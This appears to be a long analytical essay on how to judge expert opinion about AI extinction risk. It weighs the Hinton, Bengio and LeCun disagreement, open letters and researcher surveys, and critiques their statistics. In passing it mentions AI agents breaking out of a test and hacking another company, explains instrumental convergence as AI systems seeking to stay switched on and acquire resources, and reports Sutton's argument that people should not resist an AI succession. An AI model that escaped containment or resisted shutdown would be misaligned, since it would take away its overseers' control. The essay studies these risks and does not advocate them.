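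Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers also choose their leaders, and if able students follow a teacher because he is usually right, their loyalty is some evidence in his favor, though weaker than the same number of separate judgments.

The three laureates have close ties, but these don't explain who agrees with whom. LeCun was a postdoctoral fellow in Hinton's lab, yet he is the one who disagrees with the other two. Bengio signed the pause letter about a month before Hinton left Google, so he wasn't following Hinton's public example. But Bengio and Hinton both reacted to the sudden improvement in chatbots at about the same time, and if that evidence misled one of them, it probably misled the other. Their agreement is worth something, but less than two independent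 opinions would be.

Hinton's estimate has a similar problem. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says his "independent personal assessment" is that AI is more likely than not to kill everyone. Yet he told CBS News that the chance of AI taking control is only 10% to 20%. The word "independent" suggests that the higher figure is his view before he adjusts for colleagues who disagree. If so, a reader who averages Hinton's public figure with LeCun's view counts LeCun's view twice.

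**Credentials.** All three laureates won the same prize, so it gives no reason to trust one over another. Citation counts favor Hinton and Bengio, whom the Center for AI Safety described in 2023 as the two most cited computer scientists. But citations show how many researchers build on their technical work. Goldman treats a credential as a sign that its holder agrees with established authorities on a subject's basic methods and facts, but there are no established methods for forecasting what superhuman machines would do.

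**Interests.** Money can sway conclusions without anyone lying. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the studies that nonprofits funded and 5% of those that drug companies funded.

LeCun's interests were plain while he worked at Meta but are harder to judge now that he is at AMI Labs. The company gains if investors think large language models are a dead end. It might also gain if people feared those models, but LeCun tells people not to. *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, a column in the Argentine newspaper Perfil, points out that he is a competitor as well as a godfather of AI. The columnist also reports that LeCun called Anthropic's Dario Amodei delusional, crazy and honest in quick succession, and remarks that conviction and business don't exclude each other, which could apply to LeCun too.

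Hinton had a stake in Cohere in 2023, but his warnings were more likely to lower its value than raise it, and he changed his mind while Google still employed him. Bengio's non-profit depends on donors who take the danger seriously, but he changed his mind two years before he founded it. Both formed their opinions before they had any interest that would favor them. LeCun was already at Meta when he first published his view on domination in 2019, so the order of events doesn't rule out that his job influenced him, though he kept the view after he left.

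Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Making that prediction now takes expertise, but on the day anyone there will be able to check it.

The three laureates share one great success of this kind. *„Este un dezastru"*, Antena 3's Romanian report on LeCun's New York Times interview, reports that he embraced neural networks as a student in Paris, when most researchers thought they had no future. A decade later he and his colleagues at Bell Labs showed that such networks could learn to read handwriting on envelopes and checks. Hinton had also embraced neural networks early. This record can't help anyone choose among the three, but it is a reason to be wary of majority opinion, because a large majority of AI researchers surveyed in 1980 would probably have disagreed with them.

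Their later forecasts are more useful for telling them apart. Hinton and Bengio admit they misjudged how fast AI would improve. LeCun has held since the first months of ChatGPT that building bigger language models won't produce human-level intelligence. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) called this opinion "more or less consensus" in January. In July, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the leading labs were very close to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. The consensus had therefore either ended by July or never existed.

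Readers will soon be able to check one of Hinton's forecasts, that an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl will happen this year or next. LeCun's forecast of a dead end has no date, so it is much harder to prove wrong.

On balance, these tests slightly favor Hinton and Bengio over LeCun, mostly because neither had much to gain by changing his mind. That is a reason to take their warning seriously, but it isn't evidence of how many of their colleagues share it.

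### Have the laureates thought harder than everyone else?

The best argument for relying on laureates is that they have thought about AI risk for longer than most of the people a pollster would reach. Many AI researchers spend their days making small improvements to a particular system and have read little about long-term dangers. On this argument, a few people who have studied the question are a better guide than a hundred who have only heard of it.

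This was a weak argument in 2023. The laureates had worked on neural networks for decades, but Hinton and Bengio said they had only recently begun to take AI's dangers seriously. LeCun had published an argument on the subject in 2019, so a reporter looking for the laureate with the longest public record on it might well have chosen him.

The argument is stronger now that Bengio has overseen two editions of the International AI Safety Report. Goldman distinguishes people who know the answers in a field from people who know the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it, and he is willing to call the second group experts in a weaker sense. Bengio surely qualifies in that sense, whether or not he is right about extinction. A reporter could therefore ask him how his contributors' views divide, as well as what he thinks himself.

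Years of thought have not brought the three laureates closer to agreement. They sounded much more alike in 2019 than they do today. Also, people who think a danger is imaginary rarely spend years studying it, so those who have studied it longest will include a disproportionate number who were worried early on.

The argument also undermines the use of laureates as a proxy for expert opinion. If laureates such as Hinton judge the danger better than their colleagues do, their opinions should differ from their colleagues' opinions, and reporters shouldn't present those opinions as what scientists in general think.

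### How advocates use the split

Reporters aren't the only people who use the laureates this way. LeCun called it a "simple fact" that the people terrified of human-level AI are rarely the people who build AI models. In a video script on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member called jai cites Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against him, and accuses him of misrepresenting the field, perhaps without realizing it.

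Two laureates are enough to establish the script's conclusion that nobody can now object that actual AI experts don't take the danger seriously. But the script also claims that a growing share of experts is worried, and its only evidence is the names of famous people who are. LeCun's "rarely" is also a claim about a share, and he gave no numbers either.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the split more carefully. In the supplement to their book, they write that two of the three scientists who "more or less kicked off the modern AI revolution" are outspoken about the dangers of superintelligence and one is outspokenly dismissive. They take the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature, comparable to alchemy, but they don't claim that the majority must be right, and they admit that disagreement doesn't prove their thesis. They argue that immaturity isn't reassuring in AI because companies can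 make their systems more powerful without understanding how they work. It usually is reassuring, they say, because physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter were nowhere near building a bomb.

Three people are enough for this argument, which requires only a serious disagreement among people who know the technology. The comparison used to support it is weaker. The two writers estimate that about 100 out of 100 scientists on the Manhattan Project would have said that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. That figure is a guess, since nobody polled those scientists. It also concerns what a war would do if it happened, which is much easier to agree about than whether it will happen. The matching question about AI would be whether a superintelligent machine that wanted to kill everyone would be dangerous, and even many skeptics might say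 yes. Experts in mature fields also disagree about the future, as economists do about whether there will be a recession next year.

The supplement advises readers to assess both sides' arguments for themselves. Philosophers who work on Goldman's problem doubt that laypeople can do this. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this approach extremely unpromising, because training gives experts a significant advantage. Still, readers can check claims about companies and governments, and much of LeCun's case rests on those.

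### Other winners of the Turing Award

A reporter who wanted more laureates could have found them. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety counted three Turing Award winners among the signers of its *Statement on AI Risk*. The names at the top of the statement now include five, because Andrew Barto won the award after signing and Joseph Sifakis, who won it in 2007, is also listed. Other laureates have stated their positions in other ways.

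| Laureate | Award | Field | Public position on AI's dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2018 | Deep learning | Warns of extinction; signed the CAIS statement |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2018 | Deep learning | Warns of extinction; signed the CAIS statement |
| Yann LeCun | 2018 | Deep learning | Not worried about extinction |
| Andrew Barto | 2024 | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Signed the CAIS statement |
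| Richard Sutton | 2024 | Reinforcement learning | Expects machines to succeed people and thinks nobody should fear it |
| Judea Pearl | 2011 | Reasoning about probability and causes | Wrote in 2019 that Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* had converted him to concern about controlling superintelligent machines |
| Andrew Yao | 2000 | Theory of computation | Co-wrote the October 2023 policy paper with Hinton and Bengio |
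| Martin Hellman | 2015 | Cryptography | Signed the CAIS statement |
| Joseph Sifakis | 2007 | Checking software for errors | Signed the CAIS statement |

The table includes only laureates who have spoken up, out of several dozen living winners, so its majority of seven out of nine is less decisive than it looks beside two out of three. Worried laureates can be found through the public statements they sign, but those who have never given the matter much thought leave no record. The total would also change with the definition of an expert. The Center for AI Safety itself lists Hellman and Sifakis under "Other Notable Figures" instead of "AI Scientists".

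Sutton doesn't fit on either side. LeCun thinks people will stay in charge. Sutton has argued, notably in a 2023 talk titled "AI Succession", that they eventually won't and that they shouldn't resist this. He agrees with Hinton that a handover is plausible but disagrees about whether it would be bad. A reporter who counted him as a skeptic would be mistaking a judgment about values for a judgment about risk.

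Researchers evidently don't always share their teachers' fears about AI. Barto signed the extinction statement, but Sutton, his former doctoral student, welcomes advanced AI. Hinton and his former postdoctoral fellow LeCun also ended up on opposite sides.

### What the signature lists count

A list of several hundred names seems to solve the problem of relying on a few experts. Three lists have been the most prominent in the debate about extreme risks from AI.

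| List | Number of signers | Researchers among them |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS statement on extinction, May 2023 | More than 350 on the first day | More than 300 AI scientists, by a later count |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | More than 50,000 at first; later more than 71,000 | No published count |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day; 1,324 by 2 August | No published count; the signers work at AI companies |

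The Center for AI Safety confirmed signers by email or personal contact, so the names on its list are real. The organizers published only the names of people above a certain level of standing, because they thought a distinguished list would carry more authority. The center classes 29 of the first 50 names as AI scientists. The other 21 include a congressman, a climate writer and a professor of constitutional law. The figure of more than 300 AI scientists comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who want readers to be alarmed, but it is plausible for a list of this kind.

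The Future of Life Institute, which had also organized the pause letter, started the second list, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. The institute named Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell among them, along with a retired American admiral, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the pope, the musician will.i.am, and Prince Harry and Meghan. An issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions five Nobel laureates. The total includes 5,000 signatures carried over from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The list is by far the longest of the three and the least informative about scientists. A petition also can't measure the scientific consensus that the signers set as a condition for lifting the ban.

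*Pacing the Frontier* looks more like a survey of people who build AI. The signers ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Fortune (2026) emphasized that these tools are meant for use if a slowdown became necessary. The statement doesn't mention extinction, but the signers see a real risk that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

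The number of signers rose so quickly that outlets gave different totals. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), includes a copy of the list saved on 28 July with 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The statement's page later showed a total of 1,171, and by 2 August the total given in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) was 1,324.

The copy from 28 July is the most useful because akrolsmir also counted employers. Anthropic had 533 signers, or 47%, followed by OpenAI with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62. The signers include well-known scientists, but also a recruiter, an account executive, a content producer and a labor economist. Many give no job title, or only "Member of Technical Staff", so the list alone doesn't show how many are researchers.

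Goldman's worry about followers applies here too. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed, and an employee who publicly agrees with her chief executive may have thought hard about the question or may simply find it easy to agree. The statement didn't come only from concerned staff, either. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that slowing down as models grow more capable was in everyone's interest.

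At least six people, including Amodei, Dawn Song and Ilya Sutskever, signed both this statement and the one on extinction, so adding the totals would count some people twice.

### The missing denominator

Even a perfect list of the researchers who signed a statement wouldn't show what percentage agreed with it, because the list leaves out everyone who considered the statement and didn't sign. If 350 people had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, they would be 88% of 400 readers but 3.5% of 10,000. Nobody knows how many people considered it, and a missing name can mean that the person disagreed, disliked the wording, feared an employer's reaction or never heard of the statement.

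A list of signatures sets a minimum for the share of a field that agrees. If 300 AI scientists signed and the field has 10,000 members, at least 3% were willing to sign, and the share who agree could be anywhere from 3% to nearly 100%. For *Pacing the Frontier*, even the minimum is hard to calculate because it's unclear which group to compare the signers with. Google's parent company employs well over 100,000 people, most of whom have nothing to do with advanced AI, so 191 signers would be a tiny fraction of its workforce but perhaps a substantial fraction of the people who train its largest models.

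How many people sign a statement also depends on its wording. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that even LeCun agreed to the Asilomar Principles of 2017, one of which is that people should plan for AI's catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Someone who expects almost no impact can accept that. Bengio and Russell signed the pause letter of March 2023, but no heads of AI companies did apart from Elon Musk. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, which didn't commit them to stopping anything, so their opinions need not have changed in between.

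One can infer little from who hasn't signed a statement, as Meta's example shows. In 2023, Time noted that Meta's employees were missing from the extinction statement. Three years later, the company's chief scientist was listed fourth among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. Meta's staff may have changed their minds, or the company may have hired people with different views. Employees may also have found it easier to sign after LeCun left, or when people at other companies were signing too.

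### Why doubters write fewer letters

A matching list of doubters would help, because it would set a maximum on the number of worried experts, as the existing list sets a minimum. But doubters have less reason to write one. People sign letters to ask for something, and a researcher who thinks that extinction is a fantasy usually wants governments to do nothing about it, which was mostly the case already. Few scientists would sign a sentence declaring a catastrophe impossible, and Kyunghyun Cho, who thought that talk of doom was crowding out real problems, said it would be ridiculous to write such a letter. Doubters also want different things, as Marcus and Togelius do, so they would struggle to agree on what else the letter should say.

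Many skeptics respond individually instead of signing a letter. Goudarzi reported that Emily Bender tweeted a reply to the extinction statement the day it came out. Reporters can quote a tweet as easily as a letter, but a tweet has one name on it, and a reader who sees 350 people on one side and Bender on the other may conclude that she is nearly alone.

The one clear counter-letter came in July 2023, when BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a statement describing AI as a force for good and not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it, several times as many as had signed the extinction statement on its first day. This doesn't show that AI experts rejected the warning, because a professional body can easily reach thousands of people who work with computers and have no special knowledge of AI.

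The nearest equivalent in 2026 is a letter Microsoft organized in defense of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison counted 235 signers, including Nvidia and Amazon. The signers are companies, so the letter isn't evidence of what scientists think. They don't deny that AI is dangerous, but they argue that relying on a few closed models is dangerous too, because outsiders can't inspect them and a failure in one would affect everybody who depends on it. OpenAI signed the letter within a few days of its chief scientist signing *Pacing the Frontier*, and he could agree with both.

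## What surveys of AI researchers found

Several teams have polled AI researchers about catastrophic risk. Pollsters, unlike the organizers of an open letter, know how many people they asked. They also hear from skeptics, who rarely have a letter to sign. AI Impacts, a small research group led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016.

### Who receives an invitation

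For the 2023 wave of their survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited researchers who had published in the previous year at any of six leading venues (five conferences and one journal). A doctoral student with one accepted paper received the same invitation as a Turing laureate, and no one needed an opinion about extinction to qualify. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

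| Wave | Respondents analyzed | Response rate | Year when machines have even odds of beating people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The response rate to AI Impacts' survey has fallen with every wave, while researchers have come to expect human-level machines sooner. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest wave as the largest survey of its kind at the time, but the 2023 wave was much larger.

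Each respondent sees only some of the questions, and the team randomly varies the wording of the same question to measure how much it affects the answers. For dates, the effect is very large. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation* the date was 2116, though an occupation is hardly more than a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, which was still 56 years in the next wave.

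### Four versions of the extinction question

Everyone who finished the 2023 survey received two questions that mentioned human extinction. In the first, they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. Each person then received one of three direct questions about extinction.

| Question in 2023 | Median | Mean |
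|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same thing | 10% | 19.4% |

Because the direct questions also count disempowerment, a researcher who answers 10% may think literal extinction much less likely than that.

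In the last row, the median was 5% for extinction caused by AI in any way but 10% for extinction caused by losing control of AI. The second can't be more probable, because it is one case of the first. The team assigned the questions at random, so the most likely explanation is that the phrase "inability to control" made people imagine a concrete scenario. A few words in the question can therefore double the median answer.

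### The middle researcher and the average one

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats both the median (5%) and the mean (16.2%) of the 1,321 answers to the general question. Reporters can quote either figure, and the mean, which is about three times the median, sounds more alarming.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. If five researchers say 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. The single answer of 64% raises the mean above the other four answers. The real survey answers have a similar distribution, with many small numbers and a long tail of large ones.

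The 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). When 241 AI models from 33 developers were asked the same question for that paper, their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Someone who asks a chatbot what AI researchers think may therefore wrongly conclude that the researchers agree. The models learned from overlapping text, some of which presumably discusses this survey, so their agreement is not equivalent to agreement among 241 people.

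Medians and means don't show how many researchers hold each view, which is what a newspaper reader most needs to know. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 51.4% must be for the question about control, since no other question had a median as high as 10%.

Most respondents (68.3%) thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction, so about a third of the whole sample was hopeful on balance but saw a real chance of disaster. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. AI Impacts concluded that there are few confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI. A story that sets Hinton against LeCun leaves out the hopeful third, which is probably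 a larger group than either man's most committed supporters.

### What changed by December 2024

AI Impacts ran the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, in the same weeks as the Anthropic resignation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, gives the fullest press account. The team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies. It then removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 replies.

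On the general question, the median had doubled from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. For the three direct questions combined, 1,489 people gave a mean of 18.2%. Fifty-one percent of them put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

Worry about AI among researchers probably grew somewhat between 2023 and 2024, but it didn't double as the median did. People asked for a probability like this tend to choose round numbers, and few will say 7%, so a small shift in opinion can double the median. If 45% of researchers say 10% or more, the median is probably 5%, but if 51% do, it is 10%. The mean on the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Some of that rise may also come from a change in who replied, since the response rate dropped by a third.

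The three figures also show how much the mean depends on the most worried quarter of researchers. If the 49% who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and the 25% who answered between 10% and 25% averaged 13%, the remaining 26% must have averaged about 52% for the overall mean to reach 18.2%. That last group would then account for about three quarters of the mean.

AI Impacts warned that its survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it uses to find participants. The effect on the results is unclear, since Anthropic's staff would probably raise the figures and Meta's under LeCun might have lowered them.

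The answers were also 21 months old on publication. The fourth wave is the best available evidence about the field as a whole, but it predates the events that put extinction back in the headlines, including AI agents breaking out of a test and hacking another company, and the resignations and petitions of 2026.

### Do worried people answer more often?

The usual criticism of ESPAI concerns its response rate, as nine out of ten invited researchers did not reply in 2024. A commenter called lilly made this criticism under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, when the response rate was still 15%. She wrote that many AI researchers aren't much concerned about the technology's risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would have answered it differently from the people who did.

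She is right that this could happen. If researchers who give at least a 10% chance of disaster were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51% in the 2024 wave would correspond to a true share of about 34%. If they were three times as likely, the true share would be about 26%. For it to be as low as 10%, they would have to have been about nine times as likely to reply. So the 51% could easily be too high by fifteen points or more, but response rates would have to differ very widely for the true share to be only a few percent.

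Grace's team checked for this kind of bias in 2023 by comparing the response rates of different groups, and most groups replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits the team could look up, but it is only weak evidence that the people who didn't reply, whose opinions are unknown, think like those who did.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds to critics who objected that the survey's famous number rests on one question that only part of the sample saw. She says that everyone who completed the survey gave an opinion on something like extinction in two different ways, and that the four question wordings produced similar medians (5% for three of them and 10% for the other). She also compares ESPAI with a rival survey from University College London (UCL), which had a 4% response rate. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that low response is a worse problem for the UCL survey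 than for ESPAI.

Her argument from the four wordings is a good reply to the charge that one badly phrased question produced the result, but the questions could still be leading, because all four mention human extinction. A researcher who had never thought much about the idea learns from the question that serious people want a probability for it, and 0% can then look arrogant. Testing for this would require asking about AI's dangers without mentioning extinction.

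Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, on the 2023 wave, makes a more political objection. It ties the survey to effective altruism and repeats the argument that speculation about the far future distracts people from present harms. One of the critics is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who thinks the press exaggerates AI doom. A pollster's allegiances are a good reason to read the survey questions closely, and AI Impacts publishes them. But the article's headline doesn't fit a survey of opinion, which could exaggerate how many people believe in the risks but not the risks themselves.

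### What worries researchers most

The UCL team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question that didn't mention extinction, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% worried most about an out-of-control AI threatening human existence. Malicious use was the top worry for 11%, misuse for 10%, misinformation for 9% and job losses for 7%.

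Ananya Karanam, who spent a summer reading and coding the replies, calls them "a clear corrective to the media hype" about existential risk. Very few AI researchers name extinction when answering in their own words. That does correct one impression a reader might get from the September 2026 coverage, that AI researchers worry a great deal about it.

But the UCL question measures what is on researchers' minds, so 3% is not the share who take extinction seriously. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in fifty years and still worry most about the fraud and propaganda she reads about every week. The worries listed above also add up to only 40%, and some answers about misuse, such as engineered diseases, could describe enormous disasters. Grace's questions measure the odds researchers give when asked, so 3% and 51% can both be accurate.

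Tech Brew (2025) reported on what appears to be the same UCL survey. In it, 51% of respondents thought that AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as good as people at most tasks, and 24% disagreed. Four in ten said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% wanted to push ahead.

### Slow down, pause or carry on

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The figures match those from a poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews, an online publication about security and technology, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026.

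Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from Romania, gives the breakdown. Asked about the pace of frontier development, 39.2% of respondents wanted it slower and 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension, a total of 54.9%. Another 25.5% would keep the present pace, and the remaining fifth gave other answers. "Stopping" in Sandle's summary is therefore stronger than what respondents chose, since the 15.7% wanted only a temporary suspension.

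"More than half" is a fair description of the 102 respondents but may not hold for the profession. The percentages fit 56 people out of 102, and even if Cybernews had drawn them at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. All the respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, but preprints counted, which is a lower bar than AI Impacts sets. Nearly 44% were from Europe and only 21% from North America, where the leading companies are.

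Many of the poll's respondents shared LeCun's skepticism about the abilities of current AI, but far fewer shared his skepticism about the danger. Fifty-two percent thought that human-level AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% were sure that present methods will be enough. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 70% thought a breakthrough necessary for AI that far exceeds the best human experts. Asked whether an AI able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found it very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and 7.8%, or eight people, not plausible at all.

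Most of these researchers doubt that today's methods are enough, and most also think that self-improving AI might endanger everyone within five years. These views are compatible because respondents may expect the breakthrough soon, and about a quarter thought that AI can already improve itself with little human help. A reporter who quotes LeCun saying that language models are a dead end is giving readers something close to a common view in the field, but his comments on extinction in the same interview don't reflect one.

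When Cybernews asked about the biggest danger of the next ten years, misuse again came first, with 37.9%. Structural harms such as concentrated power had 28.2%, and AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend had 20.4%, nearly seven times the 3% in the UCL survey. The two categories aren't identical, and more than a year of alarming news separates the surveys, but offering people a ready-made answer surely accounts for part of the difference.

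### Why researchers disagree, and how badly they guess

To find out what lies behind these divisions, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper, asking how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety research and how they reacted to its main arguments. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. LeCun's comparison of AI to aircraft with safety standards fits the first view, and Hinton's description of a machine that keeps people around to run the power stations fits the second.

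Seventy-eight percent of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the basic arguments for concern. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

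Field took this as a sign that safety researchers need to explain their concepts better, and he may be right. But the result fits equally well if people who find the subject silly don't read about it, and a single survey can't distinguish the two explanations. Either one is awkward for skeptics, because some of the doubt in the field comes from people who haven't encountered the argument they reject. LeCun isn't one of them, since he has argued against the idea of a built-in drive to dominate since 2019.

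Researchers are also poor judges of what their colleagues think. The best evidence comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey led from NYU and published by Julian Michael, Samuel Bowman and colleagues. They asked 480 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, whether they agreed with a series of disputed claims and what share of the field they thought would agree.

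One of the claims was that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues believed this, nearly three times the actual figure of 17%. Those who did believe it were vocal, well funded and often in the news.

On the claim closest to the laureates' disagreement, 36% of respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They answered several months before ChatGPT was released and before any laureate had issued a warning. The claim describes extreme damage but asks only whether it is plausible, so someone who gives it a 2% chance might still agree.

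Grace and colleagues found a milder form of the same misjudgment. In 2023 they asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level machines would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot", though the forecasts were spread across decades. If specialists misjudge their own field this badly, claims by a laureate or the director of a safety center about what his colleagues privately believe deserve little weight.

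### Other experts, other disasters

People who work on AI safety give much higher odds. In February 2026, 59 leaders in that field answered a survey connected with an event about existential risk. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was 25%, two and a half times the ESPAI figure. One commenter objected online that the organizers had heavily selected the group for its outlook, and someone defending the survey conceded the point. A journalist who attributes the 25% median to "AI experts" is presenting the views of safety leaders as those of the whole field.

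*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a larger and broader study, covering 272 people from universities, companies, governments and civil society. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, which could be in policy. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the group answered. The University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers helped run the study, announced that the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

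The Delphi panel's 10% covers a wider range of outcomes than ESPAI's 10% with no deadline, so the two aren't directly comparable, even though the panel's figure sounds far worse. The panel rated severity in ten areas of harm, including property damage, financial loss and privacy, so an outcome could count as catastrophic without coming close to human extinction. The experts' top priorities were cyberattacks, weapons, competition between developers and failures of governance.

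The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used ESPAI's definition almost word for word but set a deadline of 2050. It polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some refused to give an estimate because they thought too little was known. ESPAI records every opinion as a number, so researchers who think too little is known must either make one up or drop out.

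| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, December 2024 | 1,580 authors of papers at leading venues | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None, or 100 years in one version | Median 10% |
| NYU-led survey, 2022 | 480 language researchers | Catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | 36% call it plausible |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | Catastrophe caused by AI | This century | Over four in ten give at least 10% |
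| Delphi study, 2026 | 272 experts, many in policy | Catastrophic harm in any of ten areas | Five years | At least 10% |
| Svenska Dagbladet | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or similar loss of control | 2050 | From low to 60–80% |

The rows of this table use different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks how accurate experts' predictions turn out to be, used another in spring 2026, when it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, which retells a column for Greek readers. A 10% toll would mean about 800 million deaths, by far the worst event in history, but most of humanity would survive and might still be in charge. No pollster has asked the same group of people all of these versions, so nobody knows how much of the difference between surveys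 comes from the researchers surveyed and how much from the questions.

### Where the three laureates stand

The 2024 wave is the right survey to compare with the laureates' views because it covers the broadest group of working researchers and its wording includes the loss of control that Hinton talks about.

Hinton told CBS News that the chance of AI eventually taking control was 10% to 20%. In the ESPAI sample, 49% of respondents gave less than 10% and 26% gave 25% or more, so his range falls within the quarter of answers just above the middle. His public estimate is therefore only slightly higher than a typical AI researcher's, though newspapers call him a doomer. His "independent personal assessment", that disaster is more likely than not, would put him well within the most worried quarter. That may be the better figure to compare, because respondents weren't told to adjust their answers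 for their colleagues' views.

Bengio rarely gives a number, but in July 2023 he told Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, that he put the chance of catastrophe at around 20%. If he still holds that view, his estimate is similar to Hinton's, above the survey median and close to the mean.

LeCun treats the probability as effectively zero, and the coverage most needed to report how many researchers agree with him. The 49% who answered below 10% are a generous upper limit, because they include people who said 5% and would think LeCun reckless. The clearest direct count comes from the 2022 wave, in which 25% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at exactly 0%. They were dividing 100% among five outcomes, and some of them probably rounded a small number down. The Cybernews poll suggests a smaller group, eight people out of 102, but it came after four years of startling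 progress and its question assumed a self-improving machine.

A reasonable guess, but only a guess, is that between a tenth and a quarter of AI researchers share LeCun's view of the risk. If so, he speaks for a minority several times larger than the share of climate scientists who deny that people are warming the planet, and reporters have good reason to quote him. But a story that presents him and Hinton as the two extremes of expert opinion misplaces Hinton, whose public odds put him near the center of the field. The researchers as far from the center as LeCun, in the other direction, are those who put the risk at 50% or more.

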